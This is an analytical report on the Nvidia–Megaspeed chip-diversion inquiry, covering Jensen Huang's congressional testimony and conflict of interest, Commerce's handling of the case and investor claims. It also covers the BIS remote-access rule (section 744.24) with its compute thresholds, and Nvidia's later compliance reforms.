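
In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He said Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and could not be carried off in a backpack. His denial was too sweeping even then, because in February Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up, and its government had said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Nvidia also received Commerce's request for the Megaspeed records in May, though possibly after Huang spoke.

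Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed were even more confident. In October 2025 it told the Times that it had fully vetted the company, visited its sites several times and confirmed that it was not diverting chips. The government says Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, though Teter says it stopped that same month. Unless the cutoff came after the statement, Nvidia had already privately cut Megaspeed off when it vouched for the company.

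A year later Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied every use of its chips by Megaspeed "and counted every one". Yet Teter recalled that Nvidia's staff were refused permission to open crates, and Huang told senators that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look inside some boxes. Nvidia may have gained access later, but neither man is reported to have said so.

In a closed interview with House investigators on 1 December 2026, Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, called this the most important number Congress needed. Without it, Nvidia's count of the chips on Megaspeed's premises cannot show whether any are missing. If Nvidia had delivered 12,000 chips and found 10,000, for example, 2,000 would be unaccounted for.

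Huang's wording changed between that interview and his public appearance before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) compares the two prepared statements. In the first, Huang denied, "to the best of my knowledge", that Megaspeed had sent any chips on to China. By 3 December he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), which can be true even if Megaspeed diverted thousands of chips.

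Huang reversed himself on the wider question of whether Nvidia's chips were being smuggled at all. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott. When Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked about his earlier denials, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That answer defends his statements about Megaspeed but does not explain why he had told the public in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion anywhere.

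### Red flags before June 2025

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Huang was sincere. It is more useful to ask what Nvidia could have seen before June 2025, when the government says the company stopped selling to Megaspeed.

| Fact | When Nvidia could have known | How strong a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed started in 2023, after the first chip controls | From its first order | Moderate, since many cloud companies were new |
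| Its main customer was Alibaba | Possibly from 2022, when Nvidia's sales team apparently made the introduction | Strong reason to ask about use, but renting chips to Alibaba was generally lawful |
| Its ownership was disputed or unclear | From its first order, if Nvidia asked | Strong, because a Chinese parent would have meant a licence |
| BIS asked for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed | May 2025 | Very strong |
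| Megaspeed would not let Nvidia open some crates | Before the block, whichever date is right | Very strong, but possibly too late to count here |
| Nvidia billed far more to Singapore than it shipped there | February 2025 | Weak for any one customer |

Megaspeed's recent founding is less damning than critics suggest. Jensen Huang said he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia gave for new cloud customers in South-East Asia, and that almost all the executives there came from young companies. AI cloud services were a new business. Still, BIS regards a recent founding date as a warning sign, and a seller has more checking to do in a market full of new companies.

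Alibaba's role is the better evidence against Nvidia. The May 2025 guidance treats it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Nvidia may have known from the beginning that the user was Chinese. If so, it needed to find out what Alibaba would do with the chips, especially since the Times reports that Alibaba's AI laboratory has ties to military researchers and state-owned arms makers. A satisfactory answer would have allowed the sale to go ahead. Nvidia says it vetted Megaspeed fully, but it has not shown publicly what it asked about Alibaba.

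Sellers could accept more without verification in 2023 and 2024, so it would be unfair to judge the orders Nvidia filled then by that guidance. But BIS already treated doubt about a chip's ultimate owner or user as a warning sign, and Megaspeed's ownership raised such doubt from the start.

Critics have also pointed to Nvidia's billing in Singapore. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers there for 18% of its $130.5 billion revenue (about $23.5 billion), but goods shipped there made up less than 2% (under $2.6 billion). At least $20.9 billion of goods invoiced in Singapore therefore went somewhere else.

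Nvidia says in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and almost always have the products shipped elsewhere. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that more than 99% of the data centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. This plausibly explains most of the gap. Large companies often run purchasing through a regional office, and an American cloud company with an office in Singapore could account for billions of dollars of invoices without any smuggling.

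The gap is also weak evidence about Megaspeed. If a server maker in Taiwan bought the chips and sold Megaspeed the finished machines, Nvidia would have billed the server maker, and the sale might not appear under Singapore. A small amount of diversion could also go unnoticed in a figure this large, since one per cent of $23.5 billion is $235 million, enough for several thousand advanced chips. Investigators need order and delivery records for each customer, which Commerce requested in May 2025.

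How Nvidia judged the results of its checks may matter as much as what it checked. According to the committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six common eight-chip servers. Some tolerance is reasonable, since a company with tens of thousands of chips will have a few in repair or transit. But a smuggler who knew the tolerance could stay within it at each site, so a chipmaker has to add up unexplained absences across a customer's sites and over time.

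### A conflict of interest

Jensen Huang told senators that he had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. For most of that time, she was running Megaspeed or had recently left it, and Commerce was investigating the company. He did not tell Nvidia's board. "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company," he testified, adding that the board had not asked him directly until recently.

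A chief executive with a personal tie to a customer's boss would ordinarily disclose it and leave decisions about that customer to others, so that the rest of the company can judge how much weight to give any request he makes on the customer's behalf. The House committee's summary of Teter's evidence describes such a request. In 2025 Teter learned from an email that Jensen Huang and two senior sales executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on", and he contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, soon after.

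Teter appears not to have known about the relationship. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, believed him on this point, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). Investigators asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, and he said one "must consider the possibility".

There is some evidence in Huang's favour. Teter says he immediately told Huang that Nvidia should block Megaspeed, and that Huang accepted this. Later, in May 2026, Alice Huang sought a government affairs job at Nvidia and did not get it. Huang also denies giving her sensitive or confidential information. So the relationship did not prevent Nvidia's most important decision against her company. It may have affected the timing, but nobody has shown that it did. The failure to disclose the relationship was still harmful, because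 the people checking Megaspeed did not know that their chief executive had a personal interest in the result.

Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, that it is still investigating whether the relationship broke American laws or company policies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the board's inquiry also extends to Puri.

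### Eleven days out of office

Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, according to Sharpe Research, or on 12 November, according to Reuters. The board brought him back eleven days later. A few hours after his return, Commerce posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed.

The administration took an unusual interest in who ran Nvidia. Huang told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of office at Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. The administration was also investigating one of Nvidia's customers and deciding on Nvidia's export licences. The transcript of Teter's interview does not show that the government received anything in exchange for Huang's return, but Teter said he had kept out of that process and so might not have known.

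The resignation is difficult to treat as a punishment for selling to Megaspeed, because the board acted after revelations about Huang's private conduct and reinstated him while questions about the chips were still open. He came back promising reforms, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. The board had no government finding that Nvidia had broken export law, and waiting for one might have taken years.

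### What Congress learned

In June 2026 Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify at a hearing on AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026). Six months later he answered questions in the House for more than 11 hours, and two days after that he appeared before the Senate committee.

Huang remembered little in the first session. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". He could not say how much revenue Nvidia had received from Megaspeed, describe Nvidia's due diligence or explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The two chairmen accused him of "willful blindness".

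In export law, that phrase means something close to the deliberate avoidance of facts from which BIS infers knowledge. To prove it, investigators would have to show that Huang or someone else at Nvidia suspected diversion during the sales and chose not to find out. Poor recall in December 2026 does not prove that, and emails from 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence. But according to the committee's highlights, Huang admitted that he routinely deletes his messages. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on the matter, though this cannot recover messages already deleted.

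Mast said that Teter "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Sharpe Research's comparison of the testimony supports a narrower version of that claim. Teter said he told Huang of the block "right away" and described the reason as clear. Huang first said that nobody had brought the block to his attention, then that he had learned of it at some point, and finally that he had heard of it from Teter but learned the reason only between the two hearings. Teter never said outright that he had given Huang the reason, so the two accounts may be compatible. The difference matters less for Nvidia's liability than for Huang's credibility, because an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and Teter knew about the crates.

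The more damaging evidence concerns how Nvidia organised compliance. Huang initially named Teter as the person ultimately responsible for export compliance. Teter said that he oversaw the compliance team but that the work was "a team and companywide effort", and he agreed with the suggestion that no single person had been in charge. Sharing the work is normal in a company of Nvidia's size, but it can leave nobody responsible for combining the evidence against a customer. For example, a salesperson may know about Alibaba, an inspector may have been unable to open a crate, and a lawyer may have heard from BIS.

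Teter also described how Nvidia helped shape the conditions on H200 sales to China. In early 2026, according to the committee, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions, which Teter passed to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance for edits. At Kessler's request, he also joined a call between government agencies to present the companies' position. Regulators often consult the companies their rules will affect, and a condition that no buyer would sign might have ended the sales. But Nvidia would profit from the sales, and it was representing the buyers that the safeguards were meant to restrain.

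The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use New Matrix and Maginfra, the two little-known firms in the H200 licences, as go-betweens. When investigators raised reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It did under the licence conditions, because the H200s were going to China lawfully and the conditions were meant to keep them from military and other barred users there.

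Some caution about the committee's summaries is sensible because the lawmakers who wrote them are also Nvidia's critics. Sharpe Research checked 32 statements that lawmakers made about Teter's interview against the transcript. It judged 12 confirmed and 14 right in part or in substance but not as worded. Three were not in the transcript, but some of the interview was off the record. Sharpe Research could not check the other three. The transcript did not directly contradict any of the 32 statements.

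More testimony may follow. Republican senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors over what they knew about Huang's relationships and how he was reinstated. Gallego warned Huang that a change of leadership in the coming months would bring more subpoena power, and Warren is due to become the Senate committee's chair. A subpoena from her would be much stronger than the invitation Huang refused in June.

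### Commerce's handling of the case

Critics accuse the Commerce Department of treating Megaspeed leniently because of Nvidia. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). In *TIMELINE*, the campaign group Public Citizen accuses the department of mishandling the case.

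The departments' joint statement responded to such reports, which they said contained inaccurate information. They said the Justice Department took over after the June 2025 check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also reports that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. That would be ordinary practice, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand back so that two sets of investigators do not question the same witnesses or reveal evidence too early.

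Teter's evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. He said that Kessler referred him to enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. If that is all that happened, the officials behaved properly. Other conversations could still have influenced Commerce, and the joint statement does not mention Nvidia's approaches. Although the investigation changed hands after Nvidia's lawyer called, the reasons may have been unrelated to the call.

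The handover is a much weaker explanation for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a violation, and the "significant risk" it cited in November 2026 was presumably visible well before then. The listing came seventeen months after the on-site check. Secrecy cannot have been the main reason for the delay, because Megaspeed knew about the investigation from the day agents arrived and interviewed its chief executive. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

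One possible explanation is that prosecutors wanted Megaspeed to keep trading so that they could trace its suppliers and buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could explain on 17 December, when the Senate Banking Committee wants him to testify. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.

### What investors can claim

Nvidia has paid no export penalty over Megaspeed, and losing the customer cannot have done much harm to a company with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. The larger costs have come from its obligations to investors.

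On 4 December 2026, the day after the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would file its quarterly report late because of "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed, though the accounts may still be correct. Nvidia said senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", and that investors could no longer rely on the accounting firm PwC's audit of those controls. Its shares fell further, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

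Securities rules hold Nvidia to account indirectly, but they have produced an admission that export law had not. Export investigators have to connect Nvidia to an illegal shipment, whereas securities rules require the company to report on the quality of its management. Executives' conduct can therefore create a disclosure problem even if every sale was legal.

Shareholders who want compensation face a harder task, because a fraud claim under federal securities law would require them to show that Nvidia or Huang made a materially false or misleading statement, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and caused their losses when the truth came out. The obvious statement to challenge is Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion. The request for records, the refusal to open crates and the sales block could help show what Nvidia knew, depending on when each occurred.

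Huang's later wording would be easier to defend. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare*, a case about share offerings, that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis. A statement that Huang did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips might mislead in this way if it omitted that Megaspeed had kept Nvidia away from some boxes, but he mentioned the boxes at the Senate hearing.

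Shareholders would also find it difficult to prove their loss. Nvidia's shares reacted in the same few weeks to Huang's affairs, his departure and return, the end of H200 sales to China and the delayed accounts. Shareholders could recover only for the part of the fall caused by the revelation of diversion, and experts would disagree about its size.

Shareholders can avoid this problem with a second kind of suit, brought on the company's behalf against directors and officers for failing to oversee it. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders must show that directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting legal risks, or consciously ignored warnings from one. Courts seldom find either. Teter's admission that nobody was in overall charge of export compliance would help such a claim, but Nvidia could point to its compliance team, its visits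 to Megaspeed and its decision to stop selling. The directors' best defence may be that Huang never told them about Alice Huang, though this would shift blame to him.

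## Chinese companies using chips outside China: subsidiaries and rented computing

Alibaba could use Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China. Chinese companies have had two ways to do this. A subsidiary outside China can buy chips and run them there, or the company can rent chips in another company's data centre and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Until November 2026, the rules treated the two differently. According to BIS, a subsidiary with a Chinese parent had needed a licence for advanced chips since 2023. However, the parent could generally rent the same chips without one.

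### Buying through a subsidiary

The 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese cloud company could order chips for a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS's example in the regulation was "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" operating elsewhere.

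Two later decisions put this requirement in doubt. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the best chips (the upper tier) almost everywhere. The rule also moved the parent-company requirement for those chips into the same section as the new worldwide requirement, but left the requirement for lower-tier chips where it was. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters could reasonably ask whether it would still enforce the older parent-company requirement for upper-tier chips.

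A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sellers still needed a licence for upper-tier chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were. BIS reasoned that its promise not to enforce the rule covered only the rule's new requirements, and this one dated from 2023.

BIS has the better legal argument. An agency does not repeal a rule by declining to enforce it. Under the alternative reading, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would, for a year, have needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for an H100, which is absurd. In its May 2025 due diligence guidance, BIS also told sellers to find out where a buyer's parent was headquartered, which it would have had little reason to do if the location no longer mattered.

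But BIS caused the confusion and took a year to clear it up. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the guidance as a response to industry confusion, and Morrison Foerster also found the status of these provisions unclear after May 2025. A seller who shipped to a Chinese subsidiary during that year probably broke the rules but has a good argument for a reduced fine.

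The May 2026 guidance also protected some buyers. The EAR can prohibit people from using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally, so a data centre holding such chips might have had to switch them off. BIS said that "bona fide" operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". It made no such promise to sellers, and referred readers to its voluntary disclosure procedure.

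### The half-ownership rule

In September 2025, BIS issued a separate rule that extended the restrictions on parties on the Entity List to any company in which they held at least 50%, alone or together. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a Malaysian firm, exporters would have to treat the firm as if it were listed. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule applies again after that date unless BIS extends the suspension.

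Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, warns that exporters who apply only one of the two tests will miss sales that need a licence. ByteDance is not on the Entity List, so the half-ownership rule does not cover its subsidiaries, but they still need licences for advanced chips because their parent is Chinese. The half-ownership rule matters more for goods that would otherwise need no licence, and for companies whose listed owners are not their parent.

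### Renting the chips

The starting point for remote access was a letter from BIS (2009) to a company that had asked about cloud computing. BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS still barred Americans from providing the service if they knew it would directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

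BIS (2014) returned to this opinion when a company asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reaffirmed its position, and export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

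The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. Aivres, a server maker in California, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers, containing 2,304 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The servers went into a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech to use, an AI company in Shanghai that could not have imported them.

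Each company could argue that it had not evaded the rules. Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres, but Aivres was an American company and Inspur's stake was below the half-ownership threshold. Indosat was buying for Indonesia, where the chips needed no licence at the time. INF Tech did not take delivery of any chips, and told the newspaper that it did no military research. Unless one of the companies knew of a forbidden use, the arrangement was probably lawful, even though it gave a Chinese developer the kind of computing power that BIS was trying to deny it.

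### Section 744.24

The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. It does not forbid renting as such. It attaches a licence requirement to the chips, which applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers them within a country and four things are true:

- The items are advanced chips under entry 3A090, or computers containing them.
- They are for use in a data centre that will give access, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
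- The computing power supplied in this way exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP of the chips.
- The party shipping or transferring them has knowledge of this at the time.

As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS will review license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in chips is:

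12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, drawing about one megawatt in total. In May 2025 BIS had asked for extra scrutiny of data centres ten times that size. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 server has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 are enough. The Jakarta installation's total is almost eight times the limit.

A developer can still do a lot below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 759 H100s, the same run would have taken about five months. The threshold would therefore have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, though the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did.

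BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres to stop operators from dividing a large installation among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, two separate sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers supply 7.9 million TPP apiece and need no licence under this section. If the operator links them, they need a licence because their combined total is 15.8 million TPP.

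This makes the threshold a tighter limit on training than on running models. Chips working on one training run have to exchange data constantly, so two unconnected sites are a poor substitute for a single large one. But a developer can answer users' questions from separate sites by putting a copy of the finished model at each. The threshold itself doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers.

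BIS's description leaves some doubt about whether to count several Chinese tenants separately or together, because it refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". If three unrelated tenants rent 300 H100s each, none exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined 14.2 million TPP does, so a cautious operator will count them together.

### Changes of use, exemptions and existing services

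The licence requirement follows the chips after the first sale. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, loses half of those customers a year later and rents the idle chips to a Chinese developer. The seller did nothing wrong if it did not know this would happen, but the data centre now needs a licence. Someone who bought the chips second-hand would also need one to rent them to a Chinese developer.

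A company also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual threshold for American content, which Applied Materials relied on, does not apply here.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, are exempt. BIS considers that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is sensible policy but hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train language models, and some of the largest Chinese users of recommender systems, such as ByteDance, also develop leading language models. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to trust its tenant or monitor what the tenant runs.

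Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to cut off later purchases, which is milder than a fine. The choice may reflect the limits of its powers, since a data centre that keeps renting out chips it already owns to the same customer is not obviously exporting or transferring anything.

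### Licences for five countries

Section 744.24 applies to data centres anywhere abroad. BIS added a second requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it judged the risk of diversion unacceptable. Advanced chips sent to these countries need a licence because of the destination alone, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

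Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to watch how much it rents to Chinese customers. Some examples show how the requirements fit together:

| Arrangement | Licence for the chips? |
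|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys one H100 for its office in Japan | Yes, because of its parent |
| A Japanese cloud company buys 700 H100s to rent to a Chinese developer | No, because the total is about 11.1 million TPP |
| It buys 800 H100s for the same purpose | Yes, if the seller knows, because the total is about 12.6 million |
| It buys 800 H100s to run product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No, because recommender systems are exempt |
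| A Malaysian hospital buys eight H100s for its own research | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers of its Malaysian data centre | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| It buys them to rent 1,000 to a Chinese developer | Yes, if the seller knows, because that part is 15.8 million |

The Malaysian hospital bears a burden that has little to do with remote access and that American companies competing for the same chips avoid. BIS can answer that an American parent is easier to investigate and punish. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage in some of the fastest-growing data-centre markets, which will make it harder to convince the five governments that the rule is only about security.

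### Was earlier renting lawful?

Chinese companies were already using foreign data centres remotely when BIS issued the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of those arrangements "significant but contestable".

An argument against the earlier arrangements could start from the wording of the parent-company requirement, which covers chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If a data centre orders 2,304 chips because a Chinese tenant has agreed to rent all of them, the seller is arguably supplying them for the tenant, whoever owns them. The 2009 opinion is also weaker support for such a deal than it first appears. BIS addressed it to one company and limited it to the facts that company gave, in which the provider could not see what its customers were running and jobs moved around a shared pool of machines. Those facts differ from a deal that reserves a cluster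 for one known developer.

The case for the data centres is stronger. BIS based its 2009 conclusion on the fact that the provider ships nothing to the user, which is also true of a reserved cluster. BIS also knew before the rule how exporters understood its position. In comments submitted in December 2023, BSA, a software industry group, summarised the old opinions and noted that BIS was considering new restrictions on remote access. BIS did not impose a general restriction for almost three more years. When it did, it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover the same conduct.

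American courts have been unwilling to let agencies impose large penalties on this basis. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new interpretation, which would have made drug companies liable for a practice the department had left alone for decades. The majority thought it unfair to expect an industry to guess an agency's interpretation in advance. A data centre operator could make the same argument if BIS tried to fine it for renting openly to a Chinese company in 2025.

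BIS could fairly pursue a provider that lied about its tenants or knew that one worked for Chinese military intelligence, because the rules covered such conduct at the time. A company that rented out chips openly may have known that it was defeating the purpose of the controls, and critics are entitled to say so, but BIS had told the industry in writing that its rules did not cover the service.

The claims about the past could also undermine the 90-day provision. An operator applying for a licence presumably has to describe the service it has been providing, but its lawyers may advise against this if BIS maintains that the service may have been illegal. BIS would get more candid applications if it promised not to penalise disclosed rentals from before 19 November 2026.

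### What data centres must now ask

BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that they need not ask where a customer came from. Data centres with advanced chips now have to find out most of the following:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer
- whether the customer will use the computing power itself or pass it on to someone else, since indirect access counts
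- how many chips of each type Chinese customers can use, and their combined TPP
- whether the site shares workloads with others, including sites that another company runs
- what evidence supports a claim that the work is for a recommender system
- whether any of these answers has changed since the last check

The first two questions are the hardest. A Chinese developer can rent chips through a new company in a third country, and the provider will see only that company's name and bank account. The provider knows how many chips it has allocated to each customer, but those counts are useful only if it also knows which customers are Chinese.

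Nvidia began pressuring its customers before the rule appeared. In early November it asked cloud companies worldwide to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia's sales staff made the demand orally, without an official document. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the complaint that the demand "will definitely hurt business".

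This kind of limit has little to do with BIS's legal threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's limit, while exceeding the threshold more than sixfold. A small provider that rented all its 500 chips to Chinese companies would fail Nvidia's limit but stay below the threshold. Because Nvidia gave its instructions orally, the reports disagree on whether it was counting revenue, services or chips.

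In mid-November Nvidia also warned customers that new legislation on remote access could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action by the American authorities, according to CNBC's sources, cited in Lenta.ru's *Лишившийся гендиректора техногигант предупредил клиентов о связанных с Китаем рисках* (2026). Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then told cloud providers that they would supply no chips if the providers meant to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

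The sellers' position is stricter than the law, but understandable. A seller cannot see how a data centre divides up its chips, and it risks a penalty if it had reason to expect that the Chinese share would exceed the threshold. If it refuses all Chinese tenants, it only has to check whether a data centre has any, rather than how many chips they use. This also excludes Chinese companies that want a few dozen chips for ordinary commercial work, which BIS decided not to restrict.

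### Objections on cost and enforcement

The rule affected the market within days. Owners put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many of them intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, according to Stan. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers. This suggests that Chinese companies had been an important part of the region's demand. Some of the rule's cost therefore falls on investors who built data centres for a business that BIS had allowed.

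Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Singapore's government said it does not tolerate companies that exploit their links with the country to get round foreign laws, and it is discussing the details with American officials. BIS needs that cooperation because its agents cannot inspect a data centre in Singapore without the government's consent. China has threatened countermeasures.

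BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Exporters will ask BIS about linked data centres and indirect access, and its staff may have to explain choices they did not make.

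The most serious objection is that BIS can seldom observe a breach. A site visit may reveal that a server is missing, but not who is using one that is still in its rack. To discover an unlicensed tenant, BIS would need the provider's customer records and a way to find out who was behind each account. The provider may be a foreign company with no office in the United States. BIS can threaten to cut off its supply of new chips, which is a powerful threat to a cloud company that wants to grow but a weak one to a company set up to serve one Chinese client for a few years.

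The control also covers only listed chips. The H20 is not listed, so a foreign data centre would apparently need no licence under section 744.24 to rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies for running models.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the comments' main subjects.

### The Remote Access Security Act

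Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote use of a restricted item much as it controls the item's export. It does not appear to have passed the Senate.

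The bill would still add to section 744.24. BIS must now tie every requirement to the shipment or transfer of a chip, which is awkward when the chips arrived years ago and only the service continues. With authority over remote access itself, BIS could require a licence for the service and fine a provider that lacked one. It could also regulate remote access to data centres inside the United States. Selling chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so section 744.24 appears to leave an American cloud company free to rent them to a developer in Beijing.

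The House vote also bears on the dispute over whether existing law already covered remote access. Members who thought it did would have had much less reason to pass the bill. Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2025 can point out that the House, like the industry, was acting as if the law had a gap. A court would give this little weight, because legislators often pass bills to remove doubt.

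## Nvidia's compliance reforms and chip tracking

BIS can rarely see who is using chips in a foreign data centre, so it depends heavily on sellers to check their customers. In November 2026, during Jensen Huang's eleven days out of office, Nvidia began to reorganise the part of the company that does this. By the end of the month it had also required some customers to use tracking software, and in December Congress nearly required some form of tracking by law.

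### A board committee and three senior posts

On 17 November Nvidia's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee to oversee security policy, export compliance and trade risk. Its three members, all existing directors, are Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee will meet at least four times a year and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's security and trade compliance teams were to report directly to the committee, and to Colette Kress as interim chief executive.

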